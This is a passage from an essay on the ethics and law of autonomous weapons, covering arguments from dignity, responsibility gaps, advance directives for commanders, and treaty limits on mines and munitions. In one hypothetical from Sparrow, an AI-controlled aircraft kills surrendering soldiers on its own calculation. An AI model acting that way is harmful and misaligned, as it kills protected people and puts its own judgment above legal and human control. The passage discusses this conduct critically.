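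Leveringhaus could reply that a gunner can still cancel a barrage if news of a ceasefire arrives a minute before she fires, whereas the officer gave up that power three weeks before the sailors died. This reply works if what matters is being able to reconsider whether to attack at all. But the soldiers at Anzio were reconsidering whether to kill one particular man because of what they saw him doing. A gunner firing at a map reference can never do that, so if that ability is what matters, the objection applies to her as much as to the officer.

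### Treating people as objects

Heyns thought an attack of this kind wronged its target even if a merciful person would also have gone ahead with it. In a 2016 talk that the ICRC quotes, he said that letting machines determine when and where to use force reduces people to objects, to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", and that these weapons cannot consider whether there is another way out. On this view, how a person comes to be killed matters as well as whether the killing was lawful.

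Sparrow developed a similar argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even violence in war must express a relation between people. For Sparrow, the attacker must acknowledge what makes the target legitimate, and a machine cannot do this. He also thinks that with a sophisticated enough weapon nobody really decides whether the target lives or dies, and that using one would treat the enemy like vermin.

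Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that Sparrow may have missed Nagel's point, which they take to be about how the attacker picks out the victim. On their reading, an attack respects a man if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects him if it responds to his ethnicity or his mere presence in an area. An attack with a weapon that struck only armed soldiers could meet this standard. By the same reasoning, attacking the submariners with the mine is more respectful than attacking people with a barrage, because the mine responds to the submariners' being in an enemy warship, while a barrage strikes whoever is there.

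Heller's main reply to the argument from dignity is that remote warfare has long treated people as objects. The crew of a B-52 bomber does not know the names or see the faces of the people below. In what officials called "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. Heller adds that the victim of a long-range attack cannot tell whether a person or a machine fired. He also argues that being killed by a person is not obviously better, and quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that a victim may feel more anguish if his killer could take pity on him and does not.

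The fault may still be harmful even though, as these comparisons show, it is not peculiar to autonomous weapons. Someone who already thought signature strikes degrading could accept everything Heller says about them and object to both signature strikes and autonomous weapons. Her objection would be to killing people because they fit a category, whether a machine or a human analyst makes the match.

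### Earlier systematic killing

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) compares autonomous weapons with earlier episodes in which officials sorted people into categories and had them killed on that basis. During the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country for guerrillas as if hunting game, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. In Nazi concentration camps, a coloured triangle on each prisoner's uniform showed the category the SS had assigned. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting bodies, and troops came to see anyone in loose "black pajamas" as a possible enemy.

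Renic and Schwarz argue that the process of killing with autonomous weapons resembles that of genocide in ways that weaken restraint, though they expressly deny that the two are morally equivalent. They draw on three ideas from a 1973 article by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. "Authorization" means that people take part in violence more readily when an authority approves of it. "Routinization" means that dividing the work into routine tasks leaves fewer moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right. "Dehumanization" means that people stop seeing the victims as human. In autonomous warfare, they argue, operators defer to the computer as an authority, engineers and staff divide the killing into settings and procedures, and software represents a person as data. Operators also lose some of their moral agency because they come to act as parts of the system.

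The comparison is better evidence that these weapons could lead to unlawful killing than that a lawful attack is wrong, because most of the victims in the worst historical cases were not lawful targets. The officer put the sailors in a category too, but every soldier who fires at a uniform does the same to his target, and Renic and Schwarz accept that armies have always classified their enemies. People also carried out all the earlier killing, so the comparison could equally be a reason not to rely on people. Renic and Schwarz concede that people constantly fall short of the standards they have in mind. They answer that a person can at least recognise that she ought to stop, which a machine cannot do.

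Güneysu builds on their work in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, but goes too far. He writes that Kelman's ideas help show how killing by these weapons is "not different from" the Nazi bureaucracy's mass murders. But the Nazis murdered people who threatened nobody, while the sailors were the crew of a warship at war.

Güneysu is more persuasive about signature strikes. He considers their humanitarian record disastrous, even though a pilot made the final decision and several people, some at other sites, often watched the same video. He expects autonomous attacks to have fewer safeguards. He also fears "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose the restraint they learned through practice as machines take over the work. If he is right, that is a reason not to build an army around such weapons, but it does not make the attack on the submarine wrong.

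### Whether better results would outweigh the process

The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons by their likely results, arguing that a machine would not act out of anger or frustration. Heller similarly objects that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps his anger in check, while real soldiers are often frightened, tired and biased. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan. A better sensor might have prevented those deaths, but compassion could not have, because the people who fired thought they were aiming at fighters.

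Many critics would accept autonomous weapons if the results were good enough. Heller quotes an earlier paper in which Purves, Jenkins and a colleague imagine that the weapons would reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. They accept that this might well override their objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Sparrow also grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the weapons. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who thinks no number of lives saved could justify letting a machine kill, since one either accepts that premise or rejects it.

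Renic and Schwarz reply that the promised results are speculative. They point out that learning systems improve through error, and that in war those errors will often kill people. They add that soldiers commit atrocities in cold blood as well as in anger, so a weapon that cannot be angry removes only one of the causes of atrocity.

Arkin and Heller also need to show that the better results require a machine to select the target. Much of the accuracy Heller praises comes from functions that navigate a weapon and guide it in its final approach. An army could keep those functions and still have a person choose every target. The argument from results therefore supports letting a machine choose only where people would choose worse or could not choose in time. It also does little to justify killing the submariners, because no civilians were in danger either way and the mine at most spared the officer's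 own side a dangerous hunt.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues ask whether the worry about autonomous weapons differs from the worry about long-range weapons that people guide. They begin with why soldiers may kill each other at all, and answer with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and the same liability to be killed, whichever side has the better cause. They treat it as a kind of tacit contract, in which a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and they give up the same right in return. People accept these terms by taking on the role of soldier when they enlist.

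On their account, a soldier gives up this right only to someone who can have duties in return, which requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it. A machine cannot understand this because it has no life or plans of its own to value. An enemy officer also cannot pass her permission on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her financial papers may not send them to another firm without her agreement. A soldier wounded by a sophisticated autonomous weapon can therefore resent the officer who deployed it, although he could not reasonably resent her if she had shot him herself.

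A missile officer on a submarine, by contrast, keeps to the contract even though she never sees the people she kills. She makes the targeting decision herself, and she can grasp how serious it is because she knows that she and her fellow citizens are vulnerable to attack too. Skerker and colleagues therefore think the two worries differ for a reason other than distance.

Heller would say that soldiers seldom reflect like this during a firefight. Skerker and colleagues do not need them to, because the contract requires only that the person who targets be able to. But the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds per target checking that Lavender had picked a male was also able to. On this account, a man he approved for bombing could not complain that a machine had targeted him, while a man killed by a far more careful machine could. It is hard to see why an unused ability to reflect should matter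 so much to either man.

Skerker and colleagues also greatly narrow their argument by granting that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so using one does not hand the targeting to anyone else. Their objection applies to future machines that could follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. A mine that listens for a certain type of submarine is not such a machine, so the drowned sailors have no complaint under the contract. It would be strange if the officer would have wronged them only by using a more sophisticated mine.

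Soldiers on both sides might also prefer a contract that allowed such machines, if they expected fewer soldiers to die. They would have to give up a right only to the officer who activates the machine, not to the machine itself. Skerker and colleagues reply that a sophisticated machine has enough agency that the officer no longer counts as the one who targets. Robillard would deny this, since he thinks the program only carries out what people decided. Skerker and colleagues want only to explain why many people recoil from killing by robots, and they take no position on whether good results could outweigh the objection. In a footnote, they say that one of the three does not find death by robot any more repugnant than death at the hands of a terrorist.

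### What surveys found

The Martens Clause implies that the public conscience matters, which is a reason to ask how many people share this reaction. The ICRC warns that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, but its 2018 report collects several surveys that asked about both autonomous and remote-controlled weapons, which helps separate reactions to autonomy from reactions to remoteness.

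In a 2011 survey by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 53% opposed remote-controlled drones and 35% supported them, while 81% opposed autonomous weapons and 10% supported them. In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed 1,000 people from 49 countries. It found that 71% would rather their own military used remote-controlled weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from the target, so most of these people were probably not reacting to distance in space.

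Respondents in the 2011 survey gave three main reasons for rejecting autonomous weapons. Two were about the process, namely that people should remain responsible and that people should always make life-or-death decisions. The third was distrust of the technology and fear for civilians, which better technology could in principle resolve. A 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen came closer to isolating the process by comparing autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. It surveyed members of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry, and loss of human dignity was one of the main objections. The ministry's staff trusted the autonomous weapons less than the drones but considered their actions equally fair.

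Opinion also varied by country. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them, with opposition ranging from 69% in Russia to 31% in India. Since all these surveys were done, armed forces have used weapons with autonomous modes in several wars, including the one in Ukraine, and people may have become more alarmed by them or more used to them.

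### Whether distance carries the objection

Some people object to distance itself. Leveringhaus tells of a biker at a London rally against nuclear weapons in the 1980s who had nothing against killing, but thought people should do it man to man and not by pushing a button. Some philosophers similarly argue that killing is honourable only if the killer risks his own life. Heller answers that nearly all killing in modern war would fail this test, and that sending soldiers into avoidable danger would only add to the dead. This objection depends on distance in space, but it applies to a sniper as well as to an autonomous weapon.

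The argument from dignity does not depend on distance. A guard could switch on an autonomous gun at the gate of a base and stand next to it, and ten seconds later it could shoot the first armed man who matches its target profile. If Heyns is right, that man would have been treated as an object, even though the guard was a few metres away and had acted seconds before. A delay of a week would not have made his treatment worse. Most real cases do involve distance, which adds nothing to this wrong, because people usually want autonomous weapons for places where they are not present.

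Time matters to Leveringhaus's argument. Very little can happen in ten seconds to change the guard's mind. In three weeks, the officer who laid the mines may hear that her government has opened peace talks, or she may stop believing in the war. The longer the mines wait, the more reasons she may have to spare the submarine, and she can't act on any of them. A missile that took three weeks to arrive and could not be recalled would raise the same objection, but no army would want one because its target would probably have moved, whereas a weapon that finds its own target can still be useful after waiting that long.

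## Moral responsibility for a death settled in advance

The officer who laid the mines may be at home in bed when the submarine sinks, but delay alone excuses nobody. If a man poisons a bottle of brandy and his uncle drinks it six months later, he is as much a murderer as if the uncle had drunk it that evening. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of someone who plants a garden and still feels responsible for how it does at harvest, half a year later.

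But unlike the poisoner, who chose his uncle, the officer did not choose which crew would drown. Armies usually hold whoever authorised the activation responsible, or the programmers and manufacturers if the weapon malfunctions. The ICRC accepts that this settles legal liability to some extent, but it thinks moral responsibility requires more. The target's match with the profile caused the weapon to fire, but it does not justify killing the people inside. The ICRC thinks somebody must be able to justify the attack in the circumstances in which it happened.

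Legal and moral responsibility can exist without each other. Some laws make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented, and *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) points out that such liability does not imply that anyone was to blame. Conversely, the ICRC notes doubts about whether a court could convict a user who did not know or intend what her weapon would do. She might escape punishment even if she had been careless with other people's lives.

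### A strike after twenty hours

Suppose a commander expects enemy armour to attack through a valley at dawn. At six in the evening she activates a loitering munition, which will search the valley for up to 24 hours and strike one vehicle with the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle. She has no link to it afterwards. The enemy attacks at dawn, while the munition is searching the far end of the valley, and her troops drive them back. At two in the afternoon, 20 hours after she activated it, the munition destroys an armoured ambulance taking four wounded soldiers to hospital. The law protected the ambulance and everyone in it, but the enemy builds its ambulances on the same hull as its troop carriers, and a heat sensor cannot detect the red cross on the side.

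The officer intended to destroy a vehicle that threatened her troops, so she is very different from one who aims at an ambulance. She foresaw that the munition would strike something she had never seen, but she may truthfully say it never occurred to her that this might be an ambulance.

That is a poor defence if she should have thought of it. A battle at dawn produces wounded soldiers by the afternoon, and her intelligence staff could have told her what the enemy's ambulances are like. Suppose the valley held 40 armoured vehicles at seven in the morning, including one ambulance, and ten at two in the afternoon, including four ambulances. If the munition was equally likely to strike any of them, the chance of hitting an ambulance rose from 1 in 40 to 4 in 10. She was at fault for letting the munition search for 24 hours when 14 would have covered the dawn assault, but not for preparing for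 the attack.

She can give good reasons for activating the munition and for choosing the valley, but she has no reason for destroying an ambulance, and at best an excuse. If the vehicle had been carrying fresh infantry, she would have known no more about it, but her reason for activating the munition, that enemy armour threatened her troops, would also have been a reason to destroy this vehicle. The ICRC would still object that nobody had asked why anyone should attack these soldiers at that moment. But a soldier who fires at someone in battle often has no more specific reason than that the person is an enemy, and few people think he needs one.

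The ICRC's requirement is more plausible if it means that somebody must be able to notice when the reason for an attack no longer applies. A soldier looking at the ambulance could have noticed the red cross, but the commander could not. So even if the vehicle had been full of infantry, her reason would still have applied only by luck.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that more advanced weapons could leave nobody to hold responsible. He thinks a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that is and what their reasons were. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers, knowing that they have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A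 human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army of the danger, or if the machine learned from experience, he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted a risk by using the machine, as she does when she fires artillery. But if the machine chooses its own targets, her orders do not determine what it does, and he thinks it would be unfair to punish her for its actions. We could punish the machine only if it could suffer. A machine whose suffering mattered would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

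Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. His argument applies only to machines in this middle range. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that there is any such gap. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery that may land off target, and a munition that compares heat readings with a profile is no more independent than they were. So by his own argument, the commander is responsible for the ambulance.

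His discussion of landmines is closer to her case. He argues that they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. He adds in a note that people readily hold whoever used such a weapon responsible for all the deaths it causes. The two claims are compatible, since a soldier may have to answer for laying a minefield even though nobody can explain why it killed one person and not another.

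### Answering for the risk

Simpson and Müller deny that a machine's partial independence excuses anyone, and they think the example of child soldiers supports them. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the people they killed, because he armed them knowing what was likely to happen. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone, even if she is almost competent.

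One explanation of responsibility for a weapon compares it to a bridge. Engineers cannot make a bridge safe in every possible flood, so a public authority decides how much it must withstand. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger one would have done more good elsewhere.

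Regulators would decide how reliable a weapon must be, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was built for. It might then kill one non-combatant for every 100 combatants without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

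They need the first condition because those non-combatants have not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. The second policy saves more lives but seems unfair to that million. Simpson and Müller argue that a weapon safer than soldiers would avoid this unfairness because it would reduce everyone's risk, though not equally.

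If the army had approved the munition only for searches of up to 14 hours, the commander would be in the position of the lorry driver. But suppose testers had approved it for 24 hours because it hit fewer ambulances over a whole day than pilots did. That average would hide how much more dangerous the munition was in the afternoon than in the morning. A commander who knew when the battle would take place would still be to blame for not setting the munition to stop earlier.

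Suppose a second commander did the same in the next valley, and her munition happened to strike a tank. She took the same risk with the lives of the wounded. If users are responsible for the risks they knowingly take, the two commanders are equally to blame. The ICRC reports that some people think it wrong to create an unreasonable risk even when no harm results. This is a strong reply to Sparrow, because the commander does not have to predict a particular death to be responsible for having risked it. The reply is harder to apply when she cannot estimate the risk, which the ICRC warns may happen with weapons that use machine learning. But a person who releases a weapon without any idea how dangerous it is has still knowingly taken a risk, and is probably more to blame.

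Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness differently. They suggest that a person of high standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, even if she had no other connection to their actions, in return for the prestige of her office. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Having volunteered, she could hardly complain about being punished. But she could not give the victims' relatives a reason for the attack, just as a minister who resigns after a rail crash cannot explain why the signal failed.

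### Many small contributions

Even with simple weapons, there may be nobody to blame. Leveringhaus, in the ICRC's blog series, points out that when a long causal chain leads to a war crime, it may be hard to find out who did what. Even if investigators succeed, they may find that each person involved contributed too little to be responsible for the crime.

Many people could have contributed to the destruction of the ambulance. An engineer chose a heat sensor because it works at night. Testers tried it on a range with no ambulances, and an official saved money by buying the munition without a camera. An intelligence officer listed the enemy's tanks and troop carriers but not its ambulances, because nobody had asked about them. A staff officer suggested 24 hours in case the attack came late. They all had sensible reasons, and if any of them had acted differently, the wounded soldiers might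 have lived.

Blame can be hard to assign even without an autonomous weapon. If human analysts were at fault for the strike on the school in Minab, several had probably worked on the target list over the years, and it would be difficult to single one out. But an autonomous weapon removes the person who carries out the strike. A pilot who drops a bomb usually has the latest information and the last chance to refuse, so investigators can start with him. In the valley, they would have to start with a decision made 20 hours earlier, then go back to people who had finished their work years before.

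An army can prevent some of this by giving one person the job of putting the contributions together. The commander has that job, so she is at fault if she never asked whether the munition could recognise an ambulance. But she can do the job only if other people tell her the truth. If the manufacturer had hidden bad test results from her, a court might still hold her liable, but it would be hard to blame her morally. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked" apple, to distinguish him from the bad apples who knowingly do wrong. He is sane and decent, but he is blamed for a system he no longer understands or controls.

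### Commanders and subordinates

Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that armies already know how to assign responsibility when generals leave deadly choices to people far away, and that they can do the same for autonomous weapons. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three other soldiers left their checkpoint to rape a 14-year-old girl, and Green shot her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written "None other than killing Iraqis" on a form that asked about his interests.

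Schieman blames Green's superiors as well as Green, because they should have known that he was unfit to be a soldier. He quotes a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which superiors may be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they had information that should have warned them and did not take all feasible steps to prevent it. He thinks the same standard requires a commander to learn what a weapon cannot do and to restrict when and where she uses it. He holds that the Navy's commanders were responsible for CAPTOR because they controlled when and where their crews laid the mines. Sparrow worries that this is unfair to commanders. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden.

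Green could also answer for what he did. A court tried him and sentenced him to life in prison. Another private, Justin Watt, worked out what had happened and reported it at great risk to his own life. When a munition destroys an ambulance, only the people who made and used the munition can answer for the strike. Engineers may read its log and find that the engine's heat matched the profile, but that again explains the strike without justifying it.

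Suppose the commander had posted a lieutenant in the valley instead, with orders to stop enemy armour. If he recognises the ambulance and fires anyway, he is to blame, and she may not be. But if he mistakes the ambulance for a troop carrier because the sun is in his eyes, there may be nobody to blame, as with the munition's strike. He could at least tell the relatives what he saw and why he fired, which is the answer Sparrow thinks they are owed. But if he were killed an hour later, before telling anyone, his shot would be no more wrong, so being able to answer afterwards cannot be what makes a killing permissible.

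What the lieutenant can do before he fires matters more. He knows he may have to explain himself, so he has a reason to be careful, and he can hold his fire if his orders no longer make sense. Schieman notes that when communications fail, commanders expect soldiers to work out what to do from the purpose of the mission, and that it would be quite wrong to trust a system like CAPTOR to do the same. The commander can tell a lieutenant to use his judgement for 20 hours, but if she uses a munition, she has to make those judgements herself before she activates it.

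This difference shows that a commander must not leave as much to a machine as she leaves to a subordinate, but it does not rule out leaving something to the machine. If only fighting vehicles could enter the valley, the lieutenant's judgement would be worth much less, and the commander would lose less by sending a munition instead.

### Instructions written in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders make such judgements beforehand by writing an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system that may act when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they became unable to decide. The commander would be responsible for what the system did under the directive.

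Before signing the directive, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow the simulation down for a system that acts too fast for people to follow, and speed it up for one that does almost nothing for weeks, so that she could judge the system's behaviour at a human pace. She would then record in the directive what the system can do, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions she authorises and the legal rules that apply, along with her aims, values and attitude to risk. The directive would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep for later review. It would divide responsibility for the system's functions between the manufacturer and the commander, which would partly answer Leveringhaus's worry about long chains.

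Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification. She does not defend any particular weapon. She also thinks commanders are morally responsible for what they sign only if they had the relevant information and made up their own minds, so ticking a form in a hurry would not make them responsible. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, has not committed itself to such directives.

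A good rehearsal would probably have shown the commander that ambulances would be driving back through the valley by the afternoon. She could have ended the search at eight in the morning and written down why. If the munition had hit an ambulance at seven anyway, she could have shown that she had considered the danger, estimated it at about 1 in 40 and accepted it to stop an attack. She would then have had a justification for taking the risk, rather than only an excuse.

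But she could not consider every case. Ten yes-or-no facts about a vehicle and its surroundings combine into 1,024 situations, and at two minutes each she would need about 34 hours to consider them all. She can cover many situations with one rule, such as never striking a vehicle driving away from the front, but then she is again deciding about a kind of case rather than a particular one.

The enemy might do something nobody had thought of, such as sending an ambulance towards the front to pick up men from a minefield. She could foresee other cases that the munition could not detect. For example, she could set it not to attack vehicles marked with a red cross, but if it had only a heat sensor, it would attack them anyway. Or a ceasefire at noon might remove the reason for the mission, but the munition would still strike at two.

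A cautious commander might set the munition to hold its fire in any situation her directive did not cover, but this would work only if the munition could detect such situations. Devitt admits that it is very hard to know in advance when a system will be untrustworthy. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the objects are cardboard cut-outs of wheels set out as a decoy.

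She also admits that her medical model has a poor record. She cites evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change quickly and people cannot discuss every course an illness might take. She hopes that planning for a machine will be easier, because people can limit what it does and it cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. But that inability to depart from the authorisation is a problem in a case the commander did not foresee. If a patient with incurable cancer has refused a ventilator and then catches a treatable infection, her doctor and family can ask whether she meant her refusal to cover it, whereas nobody is in the valley to ask what the commander meant.

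The patient was also deciding about her own body. Devitt considers the objection that a commander who signs a directive is not in danger herself, and replies that she risks legal punishment and lasting psychological harm if the weapon does something terrible. But the wounded soldiers had no part in writing the directive. Their families could learn from it who had accepted a 1 in 40 chance of hitting an ambulance, and why. Nobody had a reason for destroying this particular ambulance, so the families would not find one in the directive.

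## Time and area limits in treaties and military rules

No treaty sets how long a loitering munition may search a valley, so the commander whose munition destroyed the ambulance had to work out for herself that 14 hours would have been enough and 24 were too many. Mines also strike after the people who placed them have left, and states began limiting them by treaty in 1907.

### One hour for a drifting mine

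A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. Russia and Japan laid many of them off the coast of China during their war of 1904–05, and some broke loose and drifted. At the 1907 Hague peace conference, the Chinese delegation said that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people going about peaceful business.

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) allowed navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if these became harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". The delegates thought it "impossible to forbid" contact mines but wanted to protect peaceful shipping as far as they could (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

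The hour starts when the crew loses control of the mines, not when it lays them. If a crew dropped mines in front of a pursuing warship and controlled them for five hours, the mines could stay live for up to six hours. But the convention does not define control, so it is unclear whether a crew controls a drifting mine if it can watch the mine and warn off a ferry but cannot disarm the mine.

Limiting how long a drifting mine works also limits where it can strike. In a current of 2 knots, a mine that becomes harmless after an hour can drift at most 2 nautical miles from where the crew released it, so it can only endanger ships within a circle of about 13 square nautical miles. If it stays live for a day, it can drift up to 48 nautical miles, and the circle grows to more than 7,200 square nautical miles.

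An anchor keeps a mine in one place, and the delegates set no time limit for anchored mines, which had to become harmless only if they broke loose. Torpedoes had to become harmless once they missed, since a live torpedo adrift is no longer going where anyone aimed it.

Anchored mines could therefore stay armed for a long time. States promised to do "their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching a minefield, they were to tell shipowners where it was as soon as military needs allowed. After the war, each state was to remove its own mines. States also agreed not to lay contact mines off an enemy's ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", but a navy could get round this by saying it also hoped to sink a warship.

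The convention applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined it. A later article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also leaves out modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field, so its rules on contact mines would not cover CAPTOR. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

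### Thirty days and 120 days

In 1996, states set much more exact limits for landmines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons meets under it.

Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of anti-personnel mines in minutes. Soldiers can only estimate where each one has landed, so the mines are hard to fence off or find again, and people who return to their fields months later may step on one. The protocol therefore limits how long the mines work. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

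If an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet this standard, all 1,000 may be live for 30 days, 100 for another 90 days, and one for years. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 46,000 live days, counting each mine separately, compared with 7.3 million for 1,000 mines that never switch off. But it is hard to prove that mines are this reliable. If testers tried only complete mines, about 3,000 in a row would have to go dead for them to be 95% confident that the mines meet the 120-day limit.

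Soldiers who place mines by hand can choose between limiting the time and controlling the place.

| Type of anti-personnel mine | Limit on time | Condition on place |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered by aircraft or artillery | 30 days, with a backup at 120 days | Army records the estimated area |
| Placed by hand, no fence | 30 days, with a backup at 120 days | Army records the location |
| Placed by hand, fenced and marked | None | Soldiers watch the area and clear the mines before abandoning it |
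| Directional, such as a Claymore with a tripwire | 72 hours without a fence | The unit that placed it stays close, and soldiers watch the area |

An army may therefore keep a mine live for years if it keeps civilians away. The rule in the last row, for mines that throw fragments in one direction, is the only one of the four that depends on how close the users are to the mine.

The protocol gives no numbers for scattered anti-vehicle mines, but it requires that, as far as feasible, they stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which the army placed them. Under a similar rule, the commander's munition would have had to stop searching once the dawn attack was over, although someone would still have had to predict when that would be.

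The 30-day and 120-day limits protect people who return after the fighting, but not a child who steps on a mine on the third day.

### The mine ban and the states that left it

Many states thought these limits were too weak. In 1997 they agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty, negotiated outside the CCW. Its members may never use anti-personnel mines, however soon the mines would switch themselves off. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. The United States, which had mines that could destroy themselves after as little as four hours, did not join.

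The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because a person is present, comes near or touches it. The ban does not apply if a soldier watches a path and sets off the same explosive himself. It therefore depends on whether the victim or a soldier sets off the explosive, not on how long after it was laid.

That is close to the ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons. But the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, although nobody chooses which vehicle will set one off.

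Five European states have left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although under the treaty's terms a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

The ban on anti-personnel mines no longer binds the five states, but they still belong to Amended Protocol II, which sets limits on time and place. The Finnish army may now lay these mines near the Russian border, but it has to either fence and watch them or fit them with the two mechanisms.

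### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy that the department can change without asking Congress. The department issued the first edition in 2012 and the current one on 25 January 2023. Sari was still citing the 2023 edition in 2026.

The 2012 edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 required an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operator intended. The 2023 edition added a matching limit on geographic area. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. The department wanted to prevent failures that could lead to unintended strikes, such as a munition that keeps flying after its mission should have ended and hits a target in the next town.

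The directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a two-day search of 100 square kilometres, a weapon that stays within those limits meets the requirement. The munition that hit the ambulance also met the requirement, because it struck within 24 hours and inside the valley. Another part of the directive might still cover the commander's mistake, because it requires people to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

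The directive also excludes mines, so an American torpedo mine could wait on the seabed for months without being subject to the time requirement.

### The ICRC's limits and the draft of December 2025

In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states agree by treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as a tank, and not those that become so through use, such as a farmer's lorry carrying shells. States would also limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, so that a user could judge a specific attack. They would use the weapons only where there are no civilians, and under the supervision of people who could intervene and switch them off.

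The ICRC gave no figure for time or area, and neither did the UN expert group when it took up similar ideas. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes that the group had already said in 2023 that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations.

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is more detailed. It says states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also keep the weapon inside "a defined perimeter" and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the attack.

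A limit on the number of engagements caps how many mistaken strikes a weapon can make, which limits on time and area do not. A weapon that may strike only once in ten hours can make at most one mistake, while one that may strike 20 times in an hour can make 20. The user still has not chosen which vehicle the weapon hits, but she knows the maximum number of strikes her decision can lead to.

The commander's orders to her munition would have satisfied all four headings, since she had specified armoured vehicles, 24 hours, one valley and one strike. But the limits in the draft are meant to ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and she had not anticipated that ambulances would be driving back through the valley. She could therefore have set limits of all four kinds and still have chosen the wrong ones.

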